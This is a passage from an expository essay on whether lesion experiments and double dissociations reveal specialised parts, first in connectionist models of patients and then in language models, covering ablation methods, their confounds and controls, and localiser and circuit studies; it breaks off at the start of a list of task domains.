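The same study shows that results from a single trained network can be misleading. When Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still got 75% of food words right, but no more than 34% in any other category. In a patient, this might have seemed like evidence for a separate store of knowledge about food. But when they trained a second copy from different random starting weights and repeated the lesion, the effect disappeared.

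Plaut and Shallice built a new network to study concrete and abstract words. They chose twenty pairs of words that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact", and gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words only 4.7. This reflected a theory that concrete words have richer and more consistent meanings. The network produced a meaning from the letters, then a pronunciation from the meaning. The part that went from letters to meaning had only ten intermediate units and ten clean-up units. Plaut and Shallice cut each of its sets of connections at nine levels of severity, with fifty random lesions at each level. Two of the results were:

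| Connections deleted | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

This double dissociation passes Shallice's stricter test, because performance on concrete words was better after the first lesion than after the second, and performance on abstract words was worse. Both patterns also occur in people. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, mentions patient P.W., who could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, and patient C.A.V., who could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

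Plaut and Shallice attributed the network's results to the number of features each word had. Concrete words had many, so they sent strong signals to the clean-up units and came to depend on them. Abstract words had few and depended more on the direct path. After damage to the direct path, the clean-up loop could still repair many of the concrete words. Severe damage to the loop removed that support, but the direct path could still handle many abstract words. Milder damage to the loop did not reliably affect one kind of word more than the other.

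David Plaut examined this case further in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). No connection in the network was reserved for abstract words or for concrete ones, but someone who knew only the scores might have wrongly inferred a separate store for each kind. They would have been right to infer that the network had two parts with different functions, but both parts worked on every word. One produced a first approximation and the other refined it.

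The network's designers had built in the two pathways and the difference in features. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) used a simpler network without the intermediate and clean-up units, leaving only connections from letters to meaning units and among the meaning units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10% and 80% of one set of connections or the other.

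When Malharin and colleagues cut connections among the meaning units, nearly every copy did worse on concrete words than on abstract ones. When they cut connections from the letters, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words. They counted this mixture as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. However, they counted a copy as worse at concrete words if its output was further from the target for those words on average, however small the difference, so random variation could have produced some of the cases. The average difference between the two lesion sites is more convincing, and it agrees with Plaut's result.

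### Random damage and the size of the network

Plaut's opposite deficits came mainly from damage in different places. In some earlier work, random damage to a single uniform network also appeared to produce double dissociations. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater found in 1995 that such double dissociations became single ones in larger networks.

They trained networks on abstract patterns. Most followed a rule, as the pronunciation of "mint" does in English, and a few were exceptions, like "pint". The exceptions were the first to go after damage. To see why, consider one output unit, which adds up the signals it receives:

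*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is the activity of a unit in the previous layer, and each *w* is the weight of a connection. The answer is correct if the sum, *S*, is beyond some threshold. When there are many small terms, randomly deleting all but a fraction α of the connections changes the sum to roughly α*S*, whichever item the network is processing. Suppose the threshold is 2, and *S* is 10 for a rule-following item and 4 for an exception. With 40% of the connections left, the sums are about 4 and 1.6, so the network fails only on the exception. It won't fail on the rule-following item until fewer than 20% are left. Rule-following items tend to have larger sums because training on one of them also improves performance on the others.

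In a small network, one connection's contribution to a unit's input can be larger than the unit's total input. Deleting that connection can then reverse an answer, and which items fail is largely a matter of luck. Bullinaria found many such contributions in a network with 30 intermediate units but very few in one with 100. He concluded that researchers need tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task strictly requires.

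He later found a counterexample to his own rule. Networks also learn frequent items better than rare ones. When he made the exceptions about thirty times as frequent as the rule-following items, the advantage of being frequent roughly balanced the advantage of following the rule, and he could get a crossover by deleting units in one copy of the network and connections in another. He had to choose the frequencies and the damage carefully, but real languages may have a similar balance, because rare irregular words tend to become regular or drop out, leaving mostly frequent ones.

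Bullinaria does not dispute Plaut's findings. He says he and Plaut differ only over whether the two damaged pathways should count as "modules", a word he would prefer to avoid.

Large language models have thousands of neurons in each layer, so Bullinaria and Chater's finding gives some reason to expect that random damage will remove abilities in a consistent order. It gives no reason to expect this when researchers deliberately delete the most important units.

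Even a fairly large network can show a double dissociation by chance if someone damages enough copies. Juola and Plunkett argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism were just the two tails of a bell curve. In 2006 Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained one network to produce noun plurals and verb past tenses. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs stayed at 95% or more of its original level while performance on irregular verbs fell to half or less. One copy showed the reverse, completing a double dissociation.

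### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that networks like these show double dissociations without a separate module for each task, but he denies that this undermines neuropsychology. In his view, neuropsychologists choose the best available explanation, as other scientists do, and never relied on a rule for deducing modules from a double dissociation. Any explanation they choose can turn out to be wrong.

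On this view, the important question is how much more likely the evidence is under one theory than under another. Davies uses Bayes' theorem to compare a theory with two routes, *T*₂, and a theory with one, *T*₁, after someone finds a double dissociation, *DD*:

P(*T*₂ | *DD*) / P(*T*₁ | *DD*) = [P(*DD* | *T*₂) / P(*DD* | *T*₁)] × [P(*T*₂) / P(*T*₁)]

Davies estimates from Plunkett and Bandelow's results that P(*DD* | *T*₁) is about 1.3 in a million. This matches the chance that two of their damaged copies, picked at random, would show opposite patterns: 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720). To estimate P(*DD* | *T*₂), he suggests doing the same damage to a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs. If one in 10,000 pairs of that network's damaged copies showed a double dissociation, finding such a pair would multiply the odds in favour of two routes by about 75. Someone who began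 by thinking one route was 200 times as likely as two would still favour one route, but by less than 3 to 1.

The calculation treats the two patients as a random pair, but the patients who become famous are those with the most striking dissociations. Anyone who searched all 13,720 copies would certainly have found an opposite pair. A double dissociation is much weaker evidence if researchers tried thousands of lesions to find it, which is easy to do with a model. It helps to know how often each pattern occurred. Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route network produced one pattern 126 times as often as the other, and they argued that there would be no particular reason to expect such a large imbalance if the routes were separate.

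Davies thinks the real contribution of neural networks was to supply more explanations to choose from. His main example is reading aloud. Bullinaria describes K.T., who could read all the regular and invented words he was given but only 47% of irregular ones, and W.B., who could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Coltheart and his colleagues explain such patients with two routes, one that looks up known words and one that applies spelling rules.

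Plaut, Mark Seidenberg and others showed that a single network could learn to pronounce 2,998 words, regular and irregular, and then read invented words about as well as healthy adults. Their theory also has a second path through the meanings of words, but the direct path handles both irregular and invented words. Both theories can account for K.T. and W.B., so researchers have to look at other evidence, such as patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read irregular words well. Coltheart counts these patients as evidence against the network theory. Its defenders reply that people differ in how much they relied on meaning before they became ill, but Coltheart objects that nobody can check this afterwards.

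Chater also thinks that each case must be judged on its merits. He rejects the double dissociation as a general method for discovering the structure of the mind, but notes that even a single dissociation can count against a theory. For instance, W.B.'s pattern is hard for some networks to reproduce. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) were similarly optimistic about evidence from damage, and supported their view with two models of spelling whose parts are not sharply separated.

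### Damage that spreads

In *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* (1994), the psychologist Martha Farah criticised what she called the locality assumption, that the undamaged components of the mind keep working as before. If components constantly exchange signals, an intact component may behave abnormally because it receives the wrong input.

One of Farah's examples concerned patients who had lost much of their knowledge of living things, which could suggest that the brain has a separate store for such knowledge. Farah and James McClelland built a network that instead stored knowledge by type, with some units for what things look like and others for what they do or are used for. Living things had mostly visual features. When Farah and McClelland damaged only the visual units, the network also became worse at retrieving non-visual facts about living things, because retrieving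 those facts had depended on support from the visual units. Someone who assumed that damage had only local effects would have wrongly inferred that the network had a separate store for living things.

Farah thought researchers should still use patients as evidence, by building explicit models of interacting components, damaging them, and comparing the results with patients. Plaut disagreed with her about which assumption was at fault, and stated his view in the title of his published reply, *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994).

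Farah's objection is relevant to transformers because each layer uses the output of earlier layers. Deleting a component in an early layer can make later layers malfunction even though their weights are unchanged.

### The Donkey Kong transistors

Nobody knows the full design of the brain, so it's hard to check whether lesion studies give the right answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried several neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor in the Atari games console of the late 1970s. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

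Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was needed for one or two games, and some for only one. Disabling a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong, and separately one needed only for Space Invaders, produces a perfect double dissociation.

Jonas and Kording point out that it would be a serious mistake to conclude that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that many programs can use. Only one of the three games happened to need a certain operation while starting, but a fourth game might need it too. The games were software, and no part of the processor was designed for Donkey Kong. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) discusses the experiment in these terms and asks whether studying the processor is the best way to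 discover the processes that run on it.

The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start. It would be a mistake to assume that a part's function is whatever task fails without it. Jonas and Kording think lesions could have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. They also accept that removing something larger, such as the entire graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour, but they doubt this would amount to understanding the system.

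Their results don't transfer directly to language models. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games 44% of the time, whereas large networks usually get worse gradually as they lose units. A language model also has no separate game cartridge. Its abilities depend largely on its weights, and a lesion changes those weights. But a benchmark for "reasoning" or "grammar" may resemble a video game in needing many different operations, so that a model can fail it because any one of them is missing.

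### What a double dissociation can establish about a model

Suppose one lesion in a language model impairs grammar more than arithmetic, another does the opposite, and each damaged copy does better than the other on one of the two tests. If this holds on average over many similar lesions, and again in a model trained from different starting weights, then luck and a single shared resource are both poor explanations. Some components matter more for the grammar test and others for the arithmetic test, which is functional specialisation. This result would support claim (a), that damage to a model can impair one ability and spare another.

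A double dissociation would not show that a language model has a grammar module. In Plaut's network, both pathways handled both kinds of word. The system may not even have distinct parts. Shallice gave the example of two people with blind spots in different places. One can see an object 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not one at 15 degrees, and the reverse is true of the other. That is a double dissociation, but the brain areas responsible form one continuous map of the visual field.

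A double dissociation also would not establish claim (b), that the impaired abilities match human faculties. The components that matter for a grammar test might do something more basic, such as tracking which words came earlier, and the arithmetic problems might depend on that less.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity to find out, which nobody could do with C.A.V. Plaut and Shallice examined their undamaged network and found that concrete words drove most of the clean-up units almost fully on or off, while abstract words left them nearer the middle. This supported their explanation. They also expected abstract words to be better organised by meaning than concrete words before the clean-up loop acted on them, but found the opposite.

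## How can a language model be damaged, and what must a fair test control for?

A researcher can delete one part of a language model without touching its neighbour, compare the damaged copy with the intact model, and repeat the experiment on any number of fresh copies. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that researchers who study people must rely on natural experiments, such as brain injuries, or on magnetic stimulation, which is much less precise. Experiments on models can also avoid the bias that Mah and colleagues found in stroke data, because a researcher does not have to destroy two parts of a model together.

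To remove a neuron from a model, a researcher has to replace its output with some number. A bad choice of number can produce a deficit that has little to do with what the neuron did.

### Changing the weights

A layer keeps its weights in several large tables, or matrices. The simplest lesion sets a random share of one matrix to zero. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, did this to five models with about a billion weights each. If *w* is a weight, *w*′ is its new value and *s* is the severity of the lesion, then:

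*w*′ = 0 with probability *s*, and *w*′ = *w* otherwise

Roll and colleagues used lesion severities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. As in Bullinaria and Chater's networks, a 50% lesion roughly halves the numbers that the matrix produces, on average. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, usually scales up the remaining units to compensate. Roll and colleagues chose not to do this because it would have strengthened the surviving weights.

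Multiplying each weight by random noise makes a matrix's output less accurate without shrinking it on average:

*w*′ = *w*(1 + *σε*)

Here *ε* is a random number drawn separately for each weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *σ* sets the severity of the damage. Large weights tend to change the most.

Researchers can also overwrite weights with unrelated random numbers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, did so in an ordinary transformer, OLMo, and a matching mixture of experts, OLMoE. They drew each new weight from the range between −*c* and *c*, with every value equally likely, where:

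*c* = √(6 / (*n*ᵢₙ + *n*ₒᵤₜ))

The two *n*'s are the numbers of values that enter and leave the matrix. With 2,000 entering and 4,000 leaving, *c* is about 0.03. This is a standard way to set a network's starting weights, so the chosen part returns to something like its untrained state. It still sends signals, but they carry no learned information. Wang and colleagues also silenced the same parts by setting their output to zero. They used both kinds of damage because injured brain tissue can stay active while working badly.

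All of these changes to the weights affect every later input, until someone restores the original values.

### Replacing activations

A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a particular input. Researchers can leave the weights alone and replace this number while the model is running. Suppose the input *x* is "The keys to the cabinet", and the neuron's activation is *a*(*x*). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe several common replacements:

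| Method | What replaces *a*(*x*) | Can it be a lasting change? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Yes |
| Mean ablation | The average of *a* over many inputs | Yes |
| Resample ablation | *a*(*r*), where *r* is another input chosen at random | No |
| Contrasting input | *a*(*y*), where *y* is a matched version of *x* | No |

Zero and mean ablation use the same number for every input, so researchers can make them permanent. Deleting all the weights that lead out of a neuron, for example, has the same effect as fixing its activation at zero. The other two methods alter only a single run.

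A contrasting input might be "The key to the cabinet", which needs "is" where the original needs "are". Researchers often call this method activation patching. It requires matched pairs of inputs, which are easy to write for a grammar question but hard to find for an open-ended conversation. Hanna and colleagues knew of no equivalent method for weights.

The choice of replacement value can change the size of a deficit considerably. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tried contrasting values, zeros and means in a model with 32 billion weights. They ablated the neurons that mattered most for one language task and tested the model on other language tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points with contrasting values, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means. Contrasting values do more harm because they add evidence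 for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. With all three methods, accuracy on tasks that weren't about language fell by less than one point.

### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues' models have over a million neurons each, far too many to ablate one at a time on every task. To choose which neurons to ablate, they used attribution patching, which estimates what activation patching would do to each neuron:

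score = (*a*(*x*) − *a*(*y*)) × *g*

The gradient, *g*, is the change in the model's preference for the right answer per unit of activation, for a small rise in the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and *g* is 0.4. Its score is (3 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 1, so it appears to raise the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 1. Another neuron with the same two activations but a gradient of zero would score zero, because nothing later in the model uses its response to the plural to choose the verb.

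This takes very little compute. According to *SAGE* (2024), running the model twice and computing the gradients once is enough to estimate the effect of every connection in it.

The estimate assumes that the model's preference changes in a straight line as the activation changes. Let *f* be the preference and *δ* the change in activation. The true effect is:

*f*(*a* + *δ*) − *f*(*a*) ≈ *f*′(*a*)*δ* + ½*f*″(*a*)*δ*²

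Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the size of the second term by the size of the first. If this ratio is near 1, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, so examining the neuron alone doesn't reveal it. Adding the second term, and splitting the change into five small steps, reduced the error by up to 82% in a model with 8 billion weights.

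Attribution patching can also miss important components. *AtP* (2024) describes cases where attention is so fixed on one token that a tiny change makes no difference, although a large one would. In other cases, a component's estimated direct effect on the answer cancels its estimated effect through later layers.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated effects of patching connections in a model with the real effects. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were typically about twice as large. Han and colleagues defend the method by citing its strong results on a benchmark for finding important components. The method seems good enough for making a shortlist of neurons, but a claim that the model needs certain neurons should be tested by ablating them, as Han and colleagues went on to do.

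### Activations unlike any seen in training

A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so zero ablation can put a model into a state that never occurred in training. If the model then fails, it may have needed the neuron's information, or the unfamiliar value may have disrupted later calculations.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied a similar problem with deleting words from a model's input. They imagine training a model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then replacing a word with a placeholder the model never saw in training. The model will still give an answer, but it has learned nothing about the placeholder, so the answer depends largely on chance factors such as the model's random starting weights.

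Models trained on ordinary sentences together with copies that had words missing were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on incomplete sentences than models with the usual training. Both kinds of model lacked the same words when tested, so much of the usual models' failure must have come from the unfamiliar gaps.

Li and Janson apply the same idea inside a model. They distinguish deletion, which removes information the model needed, from "spoofing", in which the replacement value gives later layers misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant value that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the least harmful constant caused 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0%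 of the loss from mean ablation. So nearly nine-tenths of the loss that zero ablation caused for a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value.

In Li and Janson's experiment, values from contrasting inputs did little more harm than the best constant, whereas in Han and colleagues' comparison they did the most harm. The results probably differ because Li and Janson's contrasting inputs contained other names chosen at random, which removed the clue to the right answer without pointing to the wrong one.

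Brain damage surely also produces patterns of activity that a healthy brain never has, so an ablated model's strange behaviour isn't a reason to reject the comparison with patients. When a model fails because of spoofing, the failure is real, but it is poor evidence about what the missing component normally does. Farah raised the same difficulty about brains.

Roll and colleagues tried to address the problem by replacing weights with the matrix's average instead of zero, and got similar results. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the averages were only about 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced, so the two lesions were almost identical. When the researchers used the average of each row or column instead, the difference between damaging attention and damaging feed-forward components resembled the original result much less.

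### Weights that everything depends on

Zeroing a few weights can severely damage a language model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few individual weights that earlier researchers had identified in OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*(next token), and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

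The same lesion lowered the model's score on four-choice science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%. To answer correctly, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the other three, which it can often do even when it can no longer write sensibly. A researcher who tested language with free writing and scientific knowledge with multiple-choice questions might conclude that the lesion had destroyed language and mostly spared knowledge.

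Performance, as measured by perplexity, also collapsed in the four other models for which the earlier work had listed such weights. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five more models and saw no measurable effect, but those models may still have critical weights that aren't among their largest.

A single channel (one position in a token's vector) can be just as critical. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel from LLaDA-8B made the model repeat the same few tokens, whatever the prompt. That channel's activation was up to five times as large as the next largest. Removing the channel with the largest activation from Llama-3.1-8B, a more conventional model of similar size, slightly lowered its score on maths problems.

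If a targeted lesion includes one of these weights or channels, it will appear far more damaging than a random lesion of the same size, which will almost certainly miss them. Researchers should therefore check how well a damaged model predicts ordinary text before calling its deficit selective.

### Self-repair and shared neurons

Damage can also do less harm than the damaged part's direct contribution would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-weight model as it completed factual sentences. They measured how strongly each layer's output directly supported the model's answer, and how much support the answer lost when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with values from other prompts. Ablating a layer may also disrupt later ones, so the loss should be at least as large as the direct support, but for most layers and prompts it was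 smaller.

Later layers were compensating for the damage. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention component in layer 18, and the one in layer 20 then contributed much more than usual. Some late feed-forward components, which normally lower the score of the model's leading answer, also lowered it less. The compensation was only partial, but it happened within a single run, without further training. Nor had the model been trained to work with missing parts, since its developers had not used dropout.

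An ablated model may compensate for the damage before it produces its next word, whereas a patient recovers over weeks or months. An ability can therefore seem independent of a component that normally supports it. For example, if later layers can replace a component's contribution to factual recall but not to grammar, ablating that component will seem to impair only grammar. Ablating the component together with its likely replacement would help to reveal its contribution to factual recall.

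Neurons that serve several purposes cause the opposite problem. Subramanian and colleagues cite research by Liu and colleagues, who found that some neurons store more than one kind of fact, and that switching off the neurons for one kind could affect another. If a neuron helps with both plural verbs and closing brackets in computer code, deleting it may impair both, although neither ability depends on the other. The two deficits would occur together, much as arm weakness and poor grammar can after a stroke.

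### Controls

The most basic control is a set of random lesions of the same size, in the same layers and the same kind of component. One random lesion isn't enough, since it may happen to be unusually mild or severe. Even lesions of equal size can do very different amounts of harm, so Roll and colleagues also compared lesions that changed the model's predictions by similar amounts. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

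KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The sum covers every possible next token, where *p* is the token's probability in the intact model and *q* is its probability in the damaged one. Roll and colleagues did this matching in two of their models, and attention and feed-forward lesions still produced different symptoms.

The tasks should be equally difficult for the intact model. Han and colleagues used only questions that a model answered correctly in both the original and the contrasting version, and the models' average accuracy ranged from 81% to 85% across the four areas of ability tested. The answer format should also be the same for every task, or each ability should be tested in more than one format. Han and colleagues gave arithmetic problems both in digits and in words, which helps distinguish a loss of arithmetic from trouble reading numerals.

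A fair test needs lesions of several severities to show whether a result depends on the severity chosen. In one of Han and colleagues' models, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons for a task harmed tasks of the same kind about 13 times as much as other tasks. Ablating the top 5% harmed them only 2.6 times as much.

A fair test should also repeat random lesions with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which weights are lesioned. When Roll and colleagues compared 75% lesions on simple features of the text, such as its length and repetitiveness, two random lesions of the same component differed by 2.42 units on average, almost as much as lesions of attention and feed-forward components differed from each other (2.51). A separate check that scored symptoms found a somewhat clearer difference between the components.

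Starting weights also matter. Hinton and Shallice's network seemed to have a store of food words, but a second copy trained from different starting weights did not. Most researchers can't afford to train a large language model twice, so they usually test models from several developers instead.

Finally, researchers should use one set of questions to choose which neurons to lesion and another to test the effect. Among a million neurons, some will seem important for a particular hundred questions by chance, and reusing those questions would make the deficit look larger and more specific than it is. Han and colleagues went further and tested each lesion on entirely different tasks.

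Even a well-controlled lesion shows only that a component is necessary. To test whether a set of components is sufficient, researchers can ablate everything else. If the model still performs the task almost as well as before, they have found a circuit. Hanna and colleagues say a circuit is generally no more than 5% of the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on both a grammar test and an arithmetic test. Each test has 200 four-option questions, so guessing would score 25%. Researchers make lesion X, lesion Y and many random lesions of the same size, each in a fresh copy of the model. The table gives three invented outcomes, with the grammar score first and the arithmetic score second.

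| Model | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| Lesion X | 55%, 86% | 60%, 58% | 85%, 60% |
| Lesion Y | 87%, 50% | 57%, 60% | 68%, 35% |
| Random lesions (average) | 88%, 87% | 59%, 59% | 84%, 62% |

Outcome 1 is a double dissociation. Lesion X impairs grammar much more than arithmetic, and lesion Y does the reverse. Each damaged copy is also clearly better than the other on one test, so a single shared resource can't explain the scores. The random lesions do little harm, so lesion size can't explain the scores either.

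Outcome 2 is general damage. Lesion X lowers arithmetic slightly more and lesion Y lowers grammar slightly more, which technically fits the comparative definition of a double dissociation. But with 200 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Random lesions also do just as much harm.

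Outcome 3 is a difficulty effect. Every lesion, including the random ones, impairs arithmetic more than the other test, even though the intact model performed equally well on both. Lesion Y is also more severe than lesion X on both tests.

Real results may be mixed. If the random lesions in outcome 1 had averaged 86% on grammar and 52% on arithmetic, lesion Y would have had about the same effect as random damage of the same size. Only lesion X would then be evidence that the model has components that matter especially for one of the tests.

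## Do uniform layers develop specialised parts?

Training could still have made a transformer's uniform layers specialise. Neuroscientists find specialised parts of the brain with a standard method called a localiser. To find language areas, they scan people reading sentences and then lists of made-up words, and look for tissue that responds more to the sentences.

### Units that prefer sentences

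AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, tried this on 18 language models. They treated each position in a token's vector, at the output of each layer, as a separate unit. A Llama model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 such units. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and ranked the units by a standard statistic:

*t* = (*m*ₛ − *m*ₙ) / √(*s*ₛ²/240 + *s*ₙ²/240)

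Here *m*ₛ and *m*ₙ are the unit's average activation size for sentences and for non-words, and *s*ₛ and *s*ₙ measure how much that size varies within each set.

In ten of the models, they then set the top 1% of units to zero. One of their tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. Average accuracy fell from 82.7% to 58.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the same number of random units lowered it only to 80.8%. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", a damaged Mistral model mostly repeated the word "fool", but after random damage it still produced "the lazy dog". The effect varied considerably between models. Gemma-7B fell to 49.0% on BLiMP, while the older GPT-2 XL still scored 74.9%.

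The units also behaved like the brain's language areas in some ways. They responded most to new sentences and least to scrambled non-words, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. They responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

So the units are involved in language, but the lesion doesn't show a dissociation, because nobody found an ability that it spared. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task posed in words.

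They also borrowed two other localisers. One compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and finds brain areas that work harder on demanding problems. The other, for theory of mind, compares ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph or map. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for social tasks in four. Some of the scores show why they called the results mixed:

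| Model and test | Intact | Selected 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, maths | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, maths | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| Mistral-7B, false beliefs | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, false beliefs | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |

In the last case, random damage did far more harm than removing the supposed theory-of-mind units.

### Were they just outliers?

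Hanna and colleagues doubt even the result for language. A few neurons in a typical model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just storing these neurons less precisely can ruin the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation will tend to pick out such neurons because their activations are so large. Setting them to zero would then wreck the model whether or not they had any special role in language.

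Large activations alone wouldn't put an outlier on the list, which weakens the first part of this objection. If a unit's activations were all 20 times as large, the top and bottom of the fraction above would both grow 20-fold and *t* would stay the same. But an outlier with a very steady activation could still get a high *t* from a small difference, and zeroing it would do great harm.

The random lesions can't settle the matter, since they usually miss such units. Gemma-2B may be an exception. Removing a random 0.5% of its units hardly affected its score on a second grammar test, but removing a random 1% lowered the score from 80.2% to 65.9%, averaged over three random sets, one of which may have included something vital. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not try a better control, which would be to remove units that are as large as the language units but don't prefer sentences.

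Two of them, Badr AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf, later worked on a larger study of the reasoning and social localisers, whose results were worse for the method, though it doesn't answer the objection about outliers. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and five that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. It compared the effects of removing the most active 1% of units, the least active 1%, and 15 random sets. Removing the most active units did not do significantly more harm than the controls. On a maths benchmark, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the most active or random ones. On all three tests of theory of mind, removing the arithmetic units did more harm than removing the theory-of-mind units.

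A localiser finds units that respond differently to two kinds of input, but later parts of the model may not use that difference. For language, the choice of units clearly mattered, whatever the reason. For reasoning and social tasks, the method may have missed specialised parts, or there may have been none.

### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026) looked for circuits instead. They took their hypothesis from research on the brain. Some neuroscientists argue that a single network handles grammar, word forms and word meanings, which together make up "formal" linguistic competence, and that other networks support "functional" competence, such as reasoning, knowing facts and keeping track of a situation. If language models are organised in the same way, circuits for formal tasks should share many parts with each other and few with circuits for functional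 tasks.

The researchers tested five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The five formal tasks included making a verb agree with its subject, completing "Roses are a type of", and forming the plural of an invented noun. The five functional tasks included naming a country's capital, remembering which box an object is in, and choosing a plausible year for the end of a war.

For each task, they estimated the importance of every connection between the model's components, using a more accurate version of attribution patching. They kept the most important connections and made all the others carry values from a contrasting input. To measure how well the remaining circuit did the task, they calculated its faithfulness:

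*F* = (*m*꜀ − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

Here *m* is the intact model's score, *m*꜀ is the circuit's score, and *m*₀ is the score when every connection carries the contrasting values. Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached 85%. On average, that circuit contained 0.71% of the model's connections for verb agreement and 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects.

They defined the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Most of the higher overlaps were between tasks that were nearly the same, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital (0.43). The results showed no sign of one common language circuit.

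Circuits for arithmetic written in symbols, and for repeating random tokens, also overlapped slightly with the formal circuits, by 0.09 on average. This suggests that the use of words in both kinds of task was not the only reason the formal and functional circuits overlapped. Much of what the circuits shared was a "backbone" of feed-forward components that appeared in every circuit.

The researchers got a different answer when they ran one task through another task's circuit. A circuit for one formal task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, and a circuit for one functional task typically recovered 14% on another functional task. Circuits typically recovered only 1% or 5% on tasks from the other group, depending on the direction. When the researchers sorted the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed a separate group.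 The grouping was even clearer with circuits made of whole components or of single neurons.

Two circuits that share few connections can still partly perform each other's tasks if the shared connections are important. Hanna and colleagues therefore think this second measure deserves at least as much weight as overlap. Recovering 11% of an ability is still very little, however. The result suggests that formal tasks share some important parts, but it is far from showing that a single part handles all of them.

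### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues found much sharper divisions. They used 46 tasks, which they divided into four domains according to the brain network that they expected each to engage in people:

- **Language** (8 tasks), mostly grammatical agreement.
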